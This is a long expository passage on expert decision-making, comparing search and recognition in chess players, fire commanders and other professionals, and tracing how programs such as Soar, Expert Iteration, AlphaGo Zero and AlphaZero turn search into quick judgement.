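Another approach is to leave players too little time for much search and see how much worse they play. In 1996 Gobet and Simon used the results of Garry Kasparov, then world champion, in simultaneous matches against national teams. He faced between four and eight masters and grandmasters at once, so each game got only a fraction of his attention. With four later matches included, his median performance rating was 2682, about 100 points below his usual level, and the middle half of his results spanned about 200 points.

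Gobet and Simon considered this a small loss, and Gobet and Charness write that it still placed Kasparov among about the six best players in the world. Lassiter (2000) took the opposing side in *The Relative Contributions of Recognition and Search-Evaluation Processes to High-Level Chess Performance*. The psychologists Frenk van Harreveld, Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Han van der Maas put Kasparov at around tenth place and doubted that he would have called the drop slight. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% against them, which is a large advantage at the top of professional chess.

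Blitz chess provides much more data. Each player has five minutes for the whole game, less than 5% of the normal time. In *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (2004), Bruce Burns analyzed three samples of blitz tournaments and found that blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variation in players' ratings, a correlation of 0.9. If slow calculation explained most of the difference between stronger and weaker players, we would expect blitz to change their rankings far more.

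But a correlation measures how well the players' order and relative spacing are preserved, not how large the gaps between them are. If blitz halved every gap in playing strength, the correlation could still be perfect. Burns expected the gaps to shrink when players had less time to search, and to shrink less among stronger players, who would rely more on recognition. His data supported both predictions.

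Van Harreveld and colleagues tested the same idea in 2007 with games from an online chess server and with world championship matches. In both, the difference between two players' ratings predicted the result less well as the time limits got tighter. Unlike Burns, they found no sign that strong players depend less on slow thinking, and concluded that it matters at least as much to strong players as to weak ones.

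In 2003, Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst compared games by the same elite grandmasters under three conditions: classical games at about three minutes a move, rapid games at under 30 seconds a move, and blindfold games at about the rapid speed, in which the players could not see the position. They used a computer program to identify blunders, counting any move that was at least 1.5 pawns worse than the program's choice.

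The grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in classical games, 6.85 in rapid games and 7.63 in blindfold games. For games of average length, that is roughly one blunder per player every five classical games and one every four rapid games. The difference between classical and rapid play was statistically reliable, but that between rapid and blindfold play was not. Chabris and Hearst saw these results as evidence that search matters more than Chase and Simon had thought.

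Gobet, in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* (2003), drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. The players had lost more than five-sixths of their thinking time, but their blunders had increased by only 36.5%. He argued that their play would have suffered more if search were the key to their skill. He also pointed out that counting blunders misses the small errors that decide many games between grandmasters, and that players may have chosen safer lines when they couldn't see the board.

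Gobet's central argument is weaker than it looks, because extra thinking time adds very little search depth. Gobet and Charness write that a master narrows the choice to three or four plausible moves at each point in the tree. Each additional ply makes the tree three or four times larger, so six times as much thinking adds only about 1.3 to 1.6 plies. A player who relied entirely on search would therefore lose only a ply or two of depth in a rapid game. Neither side had a theory precise enough to predict how many extra blunders this should cause, and they had no figures for weaker players to compare with.

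Fast games also leave room for some search. Blitz players move almost instantly in many positions and save considerable time for a few critical ones. At the speed the SEARCH model assumes, a player could imagine five moves in just ten seconds. If strong players calculate faster, as Connors and colleagues found, they keep part of that advantage in a blitz game. These studies therefore compare play with much search to play with little, and the fast condition does not measure recognition alone.

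Campitelli came closer to isolating a first impression. He showed his four players 49 tactical problems for five seconds each, followed by five seconds of blank screen, and asked for the first move of the solution. The grandmaster found 23, the international master 18, the expert 4 and the Class B player 2. The players took between 339 and 369 milliseconds to react to a colored circle, and the international master was the slowest, so general quickness does not explain the gap. Recognition, perhaps with a ply or two of checking, let the two masters solve far more problems than the other players, though each still missed more than half.

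### The first move and the last

Time limits change how people play, and comparisons between strong and weak players mix up many abilities. In 2012, Jerad Moxley and colleagues avoided some of these problems by comparing the first move each player mentioned with the move that player finally chose. They had experts and weaker tournament players think aloud about tactical positions with a clear best move, then used a chess program to score both moves.

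Moxley and colleagues found that experts and weaker players both gained significantly from deliberation, on easy problems as well as difficult ones. In the same position, the first move a player thought of was on average worse than the move they ended up playing. If experts' skill lies mainly in recognition, their first idea should already be good and further thought should add little, though weaker players might gain more because they have more to correct.

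This is stronger evidence for the value of slow thought than a comparison of blitz and classical games, but it is easy to read too much into it. Players may have silently rejected an idea before they mentioned one, so the first move may already reflect some search. The final choice also depends on what the player recognizes in the positions along the way, so the improvement reflects both search and recognition. Tactical problems are also designed to reward calculation, which would improve the choice much less in a quiet position where several moves are about equally good.

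### Familiar solutions that block better ones

Recognition helps search in all these studies, but it can also interfere. Gobet and Charness describe experiments by Saariluoma in which strong players tended to choose a standard solution to a tactical problem and miss a shorter, less typical one. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, after a German word for a mental set. Something familiar in the problem brings an idea to mind, and that first idea keeps the person from finding a better one.

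Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet measured the effect in 2008. They gave players a position with two ways to force checkmate and asked for the shorter one. The smothered mate, a famous pattern in which a knight checkmates a king hemmed in by its own pieces, took five moves. The other solution took three but was much less familiar. A second version of the position was changed slightly to make the smothered mate impossible while leaving the three-move solution intact.

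If a player finds the short mate in the second version, they are able to calculate it, so if similar players miss it in the first, the familiar solution must be responsible. Many strong players did miss it in the first version. In such problems, the familiar solution reduced experts to about the level of players three standard deviations, or 600 rating points, weaker.

The effect became smaller as players got stronger, so more knowledge did not simply make them more rigid. A grandmaster knows the smothered mate at least as well as an expert does. Grandmasters may also have patterns that suggest the shorter solution, or they may be better at setting the first idea aside. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

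In a companion study, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet recorded where expert players looked after they had found the familiar mate. The players said they were searching for a shorter solution, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the one they already had, and they seemed unaware of this. Nearly all the counts of search in this dispute, from de Groot's onwards, rely on players' own reports of their thinking.

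## Expert decisions outside chess and the two-system account, 1985–2023

Self-reports are also the main evidence on how experts decide in fields outside chess, where nobody can recreate the situation and score the decision. In 1985 the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, began to interview officers who command firefighting crews. They guessed that a commander short of time would compare two options instead of a long list. Their paper *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988) reported that most of the time, the commanders remembered considering only one.

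### Interviews with fireground commanders

The researchers interviewed 26 officers, who had 23 years of experience on average, about 32 incidents. All but three were fires, and most had been unusually hard to command. Each officer first described the whole incident without interruption. The interviewers then went back over it along a timeline, asking what the officer had seen, wanted and considered at each point.

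The researchers counted a decision point wherever the officer could have done something else, and found 156. The officers themselves seldom thought of these moments as decisions, so interviewers often had to supply the alternative, even if it was one only a novice would try. At 127 of the points (81%), the officer recognized a familiar type of situation and responded in the usual way. At 11 points the officer had to invent a course of action, and at 18 the officer compared two or more. Officers therefore compared no options at 88% of the points, or 90% if one uses the figure of 16 comparisons given elsewhere in the same report. They made about 78% of the decisions in under a minute.

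These percentages are less reliable than they look. Coding one incident took three to seven hours, and the team did not formally check whether two coders working separately would have agreed. The study also recorded how commanders made decisions without assessing how good those decisions were, and some of the incidents included errors of judgment.

The commanders might also have compared options unconsciously. In his chapter in *Decision Making in Action* (1993), Klein concedes that he could not rule this out, but he puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks it happened. That is a fair answer to a critic, but it doesn't settle whether the commanders made such comparisons. A chess network's policy output scores every move in one pass, and a person whose brain did something similar would also report that a single option came to mind. The interviews are good evidence only that the commanders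 rarely compared options deliberately.

One case shows how much this depends on experience. A tank ruptured at an oil and gas pumping station, and the fire took a week to contain. The local fire chiefs had never seen anything like it. They argued for two days, spent the third planning, and finally called in consultants who had fought such fires and immediately saw what was needed. The officers compared options at 8 of the 22 decision points in this fire, and at 10 of 134 in all the others. Some of the difference may come from deciding as a group, since people who disagree have to compare their options.

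Klein's chapter also gives figures from later studies. Coders counted a decision as analytical if they found any sign that the person had compared two options, even briefly.

| Decision makers | Decision points | Decided by recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Urban fire commanders, first study | 156 | 80% |
| Expert fire commanders, second study | 48 | 58% |
| Novice fire commanders, second study | 33 | 46% |
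| Forest-fire command teams | 110 | 51% |
| Tank platoon leaders in training | 55 | 42% |
| Design engineers | 51 | 60% |

The first study has the highest figure partly because it included trivial decisions. When Klein's team looked only at non-routine command decisions, the share for expert commanders fell to 58%. The gap between experts and novices in that study is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance, because there were so few decisions. The engineers mostly relied on recognition even though they were under no time pressure.

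Klein found that people compared options more when the data were abstract, when they had to justify their choice, and when the problem involved many combinations. Chess involves very many combinations, so his results suggest that a chess master would analyze more than a fire commander. Lipshitz (1993), in *Decision Making in Realistic Settings*, makes the related point that, across the field, researchers who studied skilled practitioners found that they relied on recognition, while those who studied jurors found that they constructed stories about what had happened.

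### One fire and three forms of the model

In Klein's recognition-primed decision model, a person recognizes a situation, which brings an action to mind, and may check that action by imagining it carried out. The model has a simple form and two longer ones, and a fire in a four-story apartment building shows how they differ.

The commander saw no smoke from the front of the building, but in the basement he found flames climbing the laundry chute, a kind of fire he recognized. Firefighters attack a fire in a vertical shaft from above, so he sent crews with hoses to the first and second floors. This is the simple form, in which recognizing the situation is enough to know what to do. Recognizing it also gave him a realistic goal (putting the fire out before it spread), a cue to look for (how far up the shaft it had gone) and an expectation (that the crews would get above it in time).

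The expectation was wrong. The crews reported that the fire had already passed the second floor, so the commander had to work out what was happening. He walked back to the front, saw smoke coming from under the eaves, and pictured the fire reaching the fourth floor and pushing smoke down the hall. Klein calls this mental simulation, and the commander used it here to explain what he saw. He concluded that this was no longer a shaft fire and that the whole building was at risk. The action was again obvious to him. He called a second alarm and switched his crews to search and rescue, with the front stairway, which had hardly mattered until then, as the main way out.

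In the remaining form, the decision maker understands the situation but is unsure whether an action will work, so he first imagines carrying it out. In Klein's account, the commander did not need this check. If he had, he would have pictured his crews climbing the front stairs, reaching the fourth floor and bringing people down through the smoke. He would have given the order if the plan worked in his imagination, changed the plan if it nearly worked, and turned to the next idea if it failed.

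In one rescue from the 1988 report, the commander went through this loop several times in less than a minute. A semi-conscious woman was hanging face down from the supports of a highway sign. He first considered the standard rescue harness, but it fastens from the front, and he imagined that turning her over would endanger her and his crew. He rejected a second standard device for the same reason, couldn't find a simple way to adapt it, and then thought of the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders. It fastens from behind, so he ordered his crew to use it. The belt was made for large people in heavy coats, and the woman slipped through it, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander realized only afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists.

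Simon's word for this way of choosing was "satisficing", which means taking the first option that is good enough. It differs from tree search in using lookahead to check each option against a standard, not to rank the options against each other. In the two-ply chess example, minimax needs the lowest score for each of the three moves before it can pick one. A player who decided like the fire commander might first think of taking the rook, imagine the pawn capturing the queen, and drop the idea. If the player next thought of guarding the pawn and found nothing wrong with it, they would play it without considering the knight capture. There is also little branching, since a commander typically imagines one likely course of events, not every way the fire could spread.

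Klein and colleagues likened the commanders they studied to de Groot's grandmasters, who explored a favorite move more and more deeply. The likeness is only partial. Cortlever went back and forth among seven moves before he chose one. A tournament player also usually wants the best move available, while a commander who waited for the best plan could lose the building.

Mental simulation is also limited by what the decision maker can imagine. Klein (1993), in *Naturalistic Decision Making*, describes an American cruiser that two Iranian fighters approached in the Persian Gulf in 1988. The lead aircraft turned on the radar used for aiming missiles, which would have justified firing. The commander could not imagine pilots who meant to attack making themselves so conspicuous, so he concluded that they were harassing him and held his fire while preparing to defend the ship. The fighters eventually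 flew away. In the same chapter, an Israeli general applies this test to a Libyan airliner that had strayed off course. He could not imagine a legitimate pilot behaving as this one did, so he had the plane forced down. It was an ordinary passenger flight whose crew had lost their way, and more than a hundred people died. Both men rejected an explanation because they could not imagine it, and neither could tell from that reasoning alone whether he was right.

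### How good the first idea is

Researchers can use chess to test whether the first option a person thinks of tends to be a good one, because strong players and programs can score it. In *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess* (1995), Klein, Wolf and colleagues asked players to think aloud and had the moves rated. The first moves that players mentioned were much better than a random draw from the legal moves, which supports the claim that skill affects which options players generate, not just how they filter them later. But this is a weak test, because most legal moves in a typical position are pointless and almost anyone who knows the game would beat a random choice.

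In *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022), Medvegy and colleagues gave 34 chess players 15 seconds to choose a move in each of four positions, another 45 seconds to list other candidates, and four more minutes to reach a final choice. Two grandmasters, with help from the program Stockfish, rated the moves from 1 to 5. The ten masters, all rated 2400 or higher, chose first moves that were better than their second and third candidates. Their final choices were no better than their first moves, while the weaker groups improved with the extra time.

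This result probably conflicts less than it seems to with that of Moxley and colleagues, whose experts gained from deliberation even on easy problems. Moxley's experts had ratings of about 2200, and Medvegy's players at that level also gained from extra time. The claim that masters are different rests on ten people and four positions, and the interaction between skill and time was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The masters' moves averaged 3.75 out of 5, so they still had room to improve. They might also have gained more from calculation on harder problems, as with Campitelli's two masters.

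Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, repeated the test with 92 weaker players and the same four positions. The first move players thought of was not reliably better than the later ones, and they kept it as their final choice only 37% of the time. Together, the studies suggest that only very strong players reliably think of their own best idea first, but none shows that this idea is usually the best move on the board.

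### When intuition deserves trust

Klein's admiration for experts put him at odds with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuitive judgment. The two examined their differences and found that they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they adopt Simon's view that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition", in which a cue in the situation gives the expert access to something stored in memory. From this they derive two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough to contain valid cues, and the person must have had an adequate opportunity to learn them through practice and good feedback.

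An environment can be regular even when its outcomes are uncertain. Poker is regular in this sense because a skilled player can learn which bets are favorable, even though many of them lose. A burning building shows signs before it collapses. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a serious infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not say how. Researchers took them through particular cases and identified a set of cues, some of which were missing from the medical literature and a few of which were the opposite of the signs in adults. A stock trader has no comparable cues to learn, because if public information reliably predicted a share price, the price would already reflect it.

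People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, which infected the patients and made his predictions come true.

They also drew on a 1992 review by James Shanteau, who sorted professions by whether experience had produced real skill. The skilled group included chess masters, livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, physicists, accountants and insurance analysts. The other group included stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared in both groups because they were good at some of their tasks and poor at others. Kahneman and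 Klein think this mix is normal. For example, an auditor who is excellent with accounts receivable may be bad at noticing fraud.

Researchers sometimes infer that an environment is irregular because its experts fail, which makes it circular to explain the failure by the irregularity. Kahneman and Klein come close to this with long-term political forecasts, in which experts did no better than newspaper readers. Clinical psychology is a clearer case because statistical formulas provide an independent check on whether outcomes are predictable. In about 20 studies that Paul Meehl reviewed in 1954, simple formulas nearly always predicted outcomes better than human judges, mostly clinicians, who had at least as much information. The clinicians therefore had useful cues but were not using them well.

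Experts make errors partly because they can judge the same case differently on different occasions. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg built a statistical model of each of 29 clinicians from the diagnoses they had made, then tested both model and clinician on new cases. The models, whose answer to a given case never varied, nearly always did better than the clinicians they imitated.

A person's confidence in a judgment does not show that the two conditions are met. As a young army psychologist in Israel, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt strongly that he knew how each would turn out. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless, but his conviction stayed as strong as before. He and Klein explain that confidence tends to depend on how consistent the available information is, even if there is little of it and it is poor. Larrick and Feiler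 (2015) report in *Expertise in Decision Making* that people who are 90% confident of a prediction are typically right about 70% of the time.

Both conditions hold unusually well for a chess player, because the rules never change and every game ends in a result. They also hold for a network that learns by playing chess, at least in the kinds of positions it often encounters.

### From two systems to two types of process

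Psychologists often describe this mixture of recognition and checking in terms of two systems. System 1 is automatic and nearly effortless, while System 2 is deliberate and needs attention. Kahneman and Klein apply these labels to the fireground model, in which an option comes to mind automatically (System 1) and the commander then deliberately imagines carrying it out (System 2). Researchers have since borrowed the labels for language models.

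The popular version of the theory describes System 1 as fast, unconscious, effortless, evolutionarily old and prone to error, and System 2 as the opposite in every respect. Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich, two of the theory's main developers, defended a narrower version in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013). They preferred to speak of two types of processing, because "systems" suggests two separate mechanisms in the brain.

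In their definition, a Type 1 process runs by itself once triggered and does not need working memory, the small store in which people hold and manipulate information. A Type 2 process needs working memory and allows hypothetical thinking, in which a person reasons about an imagined situation without confusing it with the real one. The two types often differ in speed, effort and awareness, but these differences do not define them, and either type can produce right or wrong answers. Type 1 processes usually supply a default response, which Type 2 thinking may accept, change or replace.

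Some of the evidence for the two-system account comes from experiments that occupy people's working memory with a second task or give them too little time to think. On reasoning problems where logic and prior belief point to different answers, they then tend to give fewer logical answers and more that fit their beliefs. Following a chess line several plies ahead is a good example of Type 2 processing, because the player has to keep the imagined board separate from the real one. The distinction between Type 1 and Type 2 processing resembles the one between model-free and model-based choice, though neither of those is defined in terms of working memory.

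Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul had criticized two-system theories in *Two Is Not Always Better Than One* (2009). They argued that the theories were too vague to test properly and that many of the contrasts are matters of degree. If there are two systems, researchers should be able to show that each can work without the other, and an experiment in which one manipulation affects fast answers more than slow ones does not show this. Evans and Stanovich's narrower definition answers part of the objection, since a theory with one defining feature doesn't require a dozen others to occur with it. But if speed is only a common feature of Type 1 processing, the fact that an expert decided quickly no longer establishes how the expert decided.

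Psychologists may call a process automatic because it is unintentional, unconscious, efficient or hard to control. In *The Mythical Number Two* (2018), David Melnikoff and John Bargh argued that these properties do not reliably occur together and that nobody had shown that they do. A skilled typist, for example, means to type and can stop at will, yet finds the keys with almost no effort or attention. Much expert performance is similarly intentional but nearly effortless. The fire commander's order to send hoses above the fire was fast and easy, but he certainly meant to give it.

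This argument is very damaging to the popular version of the two-system account. It is less damaging to the 2013 version, which no longer included the claim that each system's features always occur together. Working memory may not provide a clean boundary either. Checking whether a capture loses a queen uses very little working memory and calculating a 20-ply line uses a great deal, but there is no obvious point between them where one type of process ends and the other begins.

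Wim De Neys, in *Advancing Theorizing about Fast-and-Slow Thinking* (2023), questioned a different assumption, that some correct answers are available only to deliberate thought. In the standard example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5, and many never check. On the usual account, those who get it right have used reasoning to override a wrong intuition.

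De Neys and others tested this by asking people for an immediate answer, under a deadline and with a second task to occupy working memory, and then letting them think and answer again. Many of those whose final answer was correct had also given a correct first answer. De Neys therefore proposed that several intuitions, including logically correct ones, can arise together and compete. In his account, a person goes with an intuition that is much stronger than the others, but when two are close in strength, the person feels uncertain and deliberates until the uncertainty has fallen far enough.

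This account fits skilled people better than the older one does, because practice can make a correct answer intuitive. It also plausibly explains why blitz players move instantly in some positions and stop to think in others. It explains the Einstellung effect less well, because the familiar idea misled players after they had decided to think further.

### What remains of the account for experts

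The distinction that holds up best is between having an option come to mind and imagining what would follow from it. Someone can think of an option without imagining its consequences, as the commander did at the laundry chute, and imagining them puts far more load on working memory. Larrick and Feiler also cite work by Charness showing that a demanding task immediately after seeing a position does not harm a chess expert's memory of it, as one would expect if recognizing the position draws on long-term memory.

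The idea that practice shifts tasks from deliberate to automatic processing also persists. Larrick and Feiler describe learner drivers who have to remind themselves to check the blind spot, but who do it without thinking after thousands of hours. Much research on judgment treats System 2 as the source of good decisions and the corrector of System 1's mistakes, but they point out that an expert's automatic responses may be the best available.

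A medical experiment they describe supports this. Doctors diagnosed skin conditions from a photograph, from an accurate list of its visible features, or from the list followed by the photograph. Residents, the least experienced group, did better when they read the list before looking at the photograph. Experienced family doctors and dermatologists did worse with the list, apparently because it distracted them from the features that mattered. A slow judgment is therefore not necessarily sound. Whether quick or deliberate judgment works better depends on who is deciding and on whether Kahneman and Klein's two conditions have been met.

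Experts rely on quick recognition at every step of slowly checking a first guess, so their decisions don't fit well into a quick stage followed by a slow one. A fire commander can imagine where the smoke will go next only because he has seen many fires, and he doesn't calculate its path. A chess player's search depends on recognition in the same way.

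## Programs that turn search into quick judgement, 1986–2024

Practice seems to turn slow reasoning into quick responses, but psychologists can rarely watch this happen inside a person. Programmers can build a system that changes this way and inspect every step. One example is Soar, a general problem-solving program from the early 1980s. According to *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022), the human mind inspired Soar's structure, and the program is meant to embody a unified theory of cognition of the kind proposed by Allen Newell, Simon's longtime collaborator.

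Soar stores its knowledge as rules, each with conditions and an action. When no rule settles what to do next, Soar sets up a subgoal and searches for an answer. *Chunking in Soar* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1986) describes how Soar learns from a successful search. Soar traces which features of the original situation the answer depended on, then writes a new rule with those features as its conditions and the answer as its action. The next time those features appear, the rule fires immediately and Soar does not search.

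Suppose Soar faced the earlier chess example, in which White's queen can take a rook that a pawn guards. A two-ply search would show that the pawn takes the queen, and Soar might store the rule "if a pawn guards the piece, don't take it with the queen". The rule would apply in many other positions, because the search never used the rest of the board. If the search had counted only material, the rule would also be wrong whenever the capture was checkmate.

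Laird and his colleagues called these rules chunks. Each corresponds to one of Chase and Simon's familiar patterns together with its associated moves, not to the group of pieces alone. One successful search is enough to create a chunk, whereas a neural network shifts its weights only slightly with each example. Those weights also affect its output in largely unrelated positions, so a network's generalizations are much harder to predict than a chunk's.

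### An apprentice and an expert

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) applied the idea to neural networks in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. They suggested that people learning a board game use intuition to choose which lines to analyze, and that repeated analysis in turn improves their intuition. In their method, Expert Iteration, a network serves as System 1 and a tree search as System 2. The human analogy motivated the method, but they ran no experiments on people to test it. They also described System 2 as conscious, rule-based and unique to humans, which is close to the popular version of the theory that Evans and Stanovich had already narrowed.

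Their names for the two parts are the apprentice (the network) and the expert (the search). Each round has four steps:

1. The apprentice plays games against itself, which supplies a set of positions.
2. The expert searches from each position and records which moves it prefers.
3. A new apprentice learns to predict those preferences in a single forward pass.
4. The new apprentice guides the expert's next searches, which makes the expert stronger.

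Anthony and colleagues tested this on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board with a chain of stones. Their first expert was a Monte Carlo tree search with no network. It simulated 10,000 games before each move, choosing moves at random once a game left the tree. After training on about 400,000 of the expert's decisions, the network used a single forward pass per move and won 87 of 162 games against the expert, which made it about as good as the search it had learned to imitate.

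They then used the network to guide the search, and the combination beat the plain search in 97% of games. Each simulation took twice as long with the network, but doubling the number of simulations in the plain search gave it a win rate of only 56% against the original.

The network's playing strength also depended on what it learned from the search. One version was trained to predict only the move the search had chosen, and another to predict the share of simulations given to each move. Both predicted the chosen move about equally well, but the second was about 50 Elo points stronger. The shares show when two moves are nearly equal, so the network can concentrate on decisions where a mistake matters more.

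Later apprentices comfortably beat experts from earlier in training. The final program, with search, won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a champion Hex program, when both used 10,000 simulations. The researchers did not have access to a later version of MoHex, which is considerably stronger.

### How AlphaGo Zero chooses what to search

Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, independently developed the same method for Go, in which players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had first learned by imitating human experts. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which started from random weights and was trained without human games.

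AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move in its training games, taking about 0.4 seconds per move. Each simulation starts at the current position, follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that the search has not yet evaluated, and runs the network there once instead of playing the game to its end. The network's policy output gives probabilities for the moves from the new position. Its value output ranges from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, and the program uses it to update the average value of every move on the path.

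At each position on the way down, the program follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √(total visits) / (1 + N(a)).

Q(a) is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through the move, P(a) is the probability that the policy output gave it, and N(a) is the number of simulations that have tried it. The total is the number of visits to all moves from that position, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. The second term favors moves with a high P(a) and few visits. It shrinks as a move collects visits, so the average result gradually outweighs the policy output's initial judgement.

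The same rule works for chess. The table applies it to the three moves from the earlier example, using invented numbers, 100 visits in total and c = 1.

| White's move | P | N | Q | Second term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight takes pawn | 0.60 | 80 | +0.10 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Guard the attacked pawn | 0.30 | 18 | +0.05 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Queen takes rook | 0.10 | 2 | −0.50 | 0.33 | −0.17 |

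The knight capture has the best average and the highest probability, but the search has already tried it 80 times, so the next simulation guards the pawn. If that simulation returns +0.80, the average for guarding the pawn rises to +0.09 and the following simulation tries it again. If it returns −0.80, the average falls to about +0.01 and the search goes back to the knight capture. De Groot's players also kept returning to their main candidates and looking further each time, but a dozen times rather than hundreds.

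If the search stopped at the 100 visits in the table, the visit shares would be 80%, 18% and 2%, whereas the policy output had given the moves 60%, 30% and 10%. As in Leela, training shifts the policy output towards the visit shares and the value output towards the game's result. For each stored position, the quantity that it reduces is

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a),

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here z is the actual result and v the predicted one, while π(a) is a move's share of the visits and p(a) its probability from the policy output. In the example, the second part is 0.67 before training, using natural logarithms, and would fall to 0.57 if the policy output matched the visit shares exactly. The improved network then guides the searches in the next games.

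After three days and 4.9 million training games, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with almost the same method. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess in nine hours, with 800 simulations per move.

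### Playing strength without the search

Because the search is separate code, researchers can switch it off and let the program play the move its policy output rates highest. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues did this with AlphaZero and a Leela network in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes the same test on a more recent program built with limited computing power.

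| Program | Elo, policy output only | Elo with search | Amount of search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | 5,185 | 5 seconds a move |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 2,470 | 400 simulations a move |
| Leela (chess) | 2,292 | 2,858 | 400 simulations a move |
| Recent self-play program (chess) | 1,658 | 3,251 | 100,000 simulations a move |

Ratings are comparable only within a row, except for those of AlphaZero and Leela, which come from the same tournament. Every program loses hundreds of points or more without search. AlphaGo Zero loses 2,130, so under the Elo formula its network alone should beat the full program about once in 200,000 games. The network alone was still a very strong player, rated only 89 points below the 2015 AlphaGo, which used search and had beaten the European champion.

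In Hex, the network caught up with the search it was imitating because that search stayed the same. AlphaGo Zero's network never caught up with the full program because every improvement to the network also improved the search. Chess players are probably more like AlphaGo Zero, since better judgment also makes their calculation more effective. This could partly explain why Charness's Canadian player gained 700 rating points without searching much deeper.

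More search is an inefficient way to make up for poor judgment. In the recent chess program, the last tenfold increase in simulations added only 137 points. A much smaller network, trained by the developers to imitate the full-sized one, was 378 points weaker at 100,000 simulations a move.

### Sixty thousand positions a second

*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), the journal version of the AlphaZero paper, reports that AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6 of 1,000 games against Stockfish. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million. (The 2017 version gives 80,000 and 70 million.) AlphaZero also won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, when it examined about one ten-thousandth as many positions. The researchers suggested that the network let AlphaZero concentrate on the most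 promising lines, which they called "arguably a more humanlike approach" to search.

AlphaZero's approach is more humanlike than Stockfish's, but it still examines far more positions than a person does. De Groot's grandmasters mentioned an average of 35 moves in almost ten minutes. Campitelli's grandmaster, who searched far more, visited about 12 positions a minute, while AlphaZero would examine 3.6 million. That is about 300,000 times as many as the grandmaster, though only about a thousandth as many as Stockfish. Players surely consider some positions that they never mention, but even if Campitelli's grandmaster had left out 99 of every 100, AlphaZero would still examine 3,000 times as many.

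Like a grandmaster, AlphaZero spends most of its effort on a few plausible moves. But a grandmaster examines only a few hundred positions, and so needs to be right about nearly every move they ignore. AlphaZero can spend thousands of simulations on a bad idea and still play well, so its success does not show that judgment of the same quality would be enough for a search as small as a person's.

### A chess network trained on Stockfish's scores

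Ruoss and colleagues tested how well a network could play chess if it learned from a search program but never searched during a game. "Amortized" in their title means that the search is done in advance, during training, an idea that also appears in debates about AI alignment. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds scoring each legal move in every position. The resulting 15.3 billion scores would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years.

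The largest network was a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, with 270 million weights in 16 layers. It takes a position and one legal move as input, and estimates the moving player's chance of winning after that move. To choose a move, the surrounding program runs the network on every legal move, typically about 30, and plays the one with the highest estimate. The program still compares options, but it never generates the opponent's replies.

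The network found every move of the solution in 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Fewer than 2% of the starting positions had appeared in training, so it could not have memorized most of the answers. Stockfish, with the settings used to produce the training scores, solved 99.8% of the puzzles and was about 400 Elo points stronger than the network in a tournament among programs. Unlike AlphaZero's network, this one learned from a fixed teacher, and Ruoss and colleagues did not expect the method to produce a player much better than that teacher.

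Ruoss et al. (2024) found, as Anthony et al. had, that a network learns more from seeing how alternative moves compare than from seeing only the best one. They trained three small chess networks on 40 million examples each. The network that learned only Stockfish's best move was about 250 Elo points weaker than the two that learned to predict Stockfish's scores.

The large network was rated 2895 against people but only 2299 against programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that this gap could arise because people resign lost games that a program would play on, because the two groups of opponents may have ratings that don't match, or because programs punish tactical mistakes more reliably. *CHSM8* (2026) gives new ratings for the same networks, based on games against Stockfish. The largest was rated 2505 and a version half its size 2584, which reverses their order in the original tournament,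 where the larger one was slightly ahead. The ratings depend so much on the opponents that none of them establishes an equivalent human level.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that one version of Leela's network won all five games against a player rated above 2100, using a single forward pass per move. The result is impressive, but five wins against an expert are little evidence of grandmaster strength.

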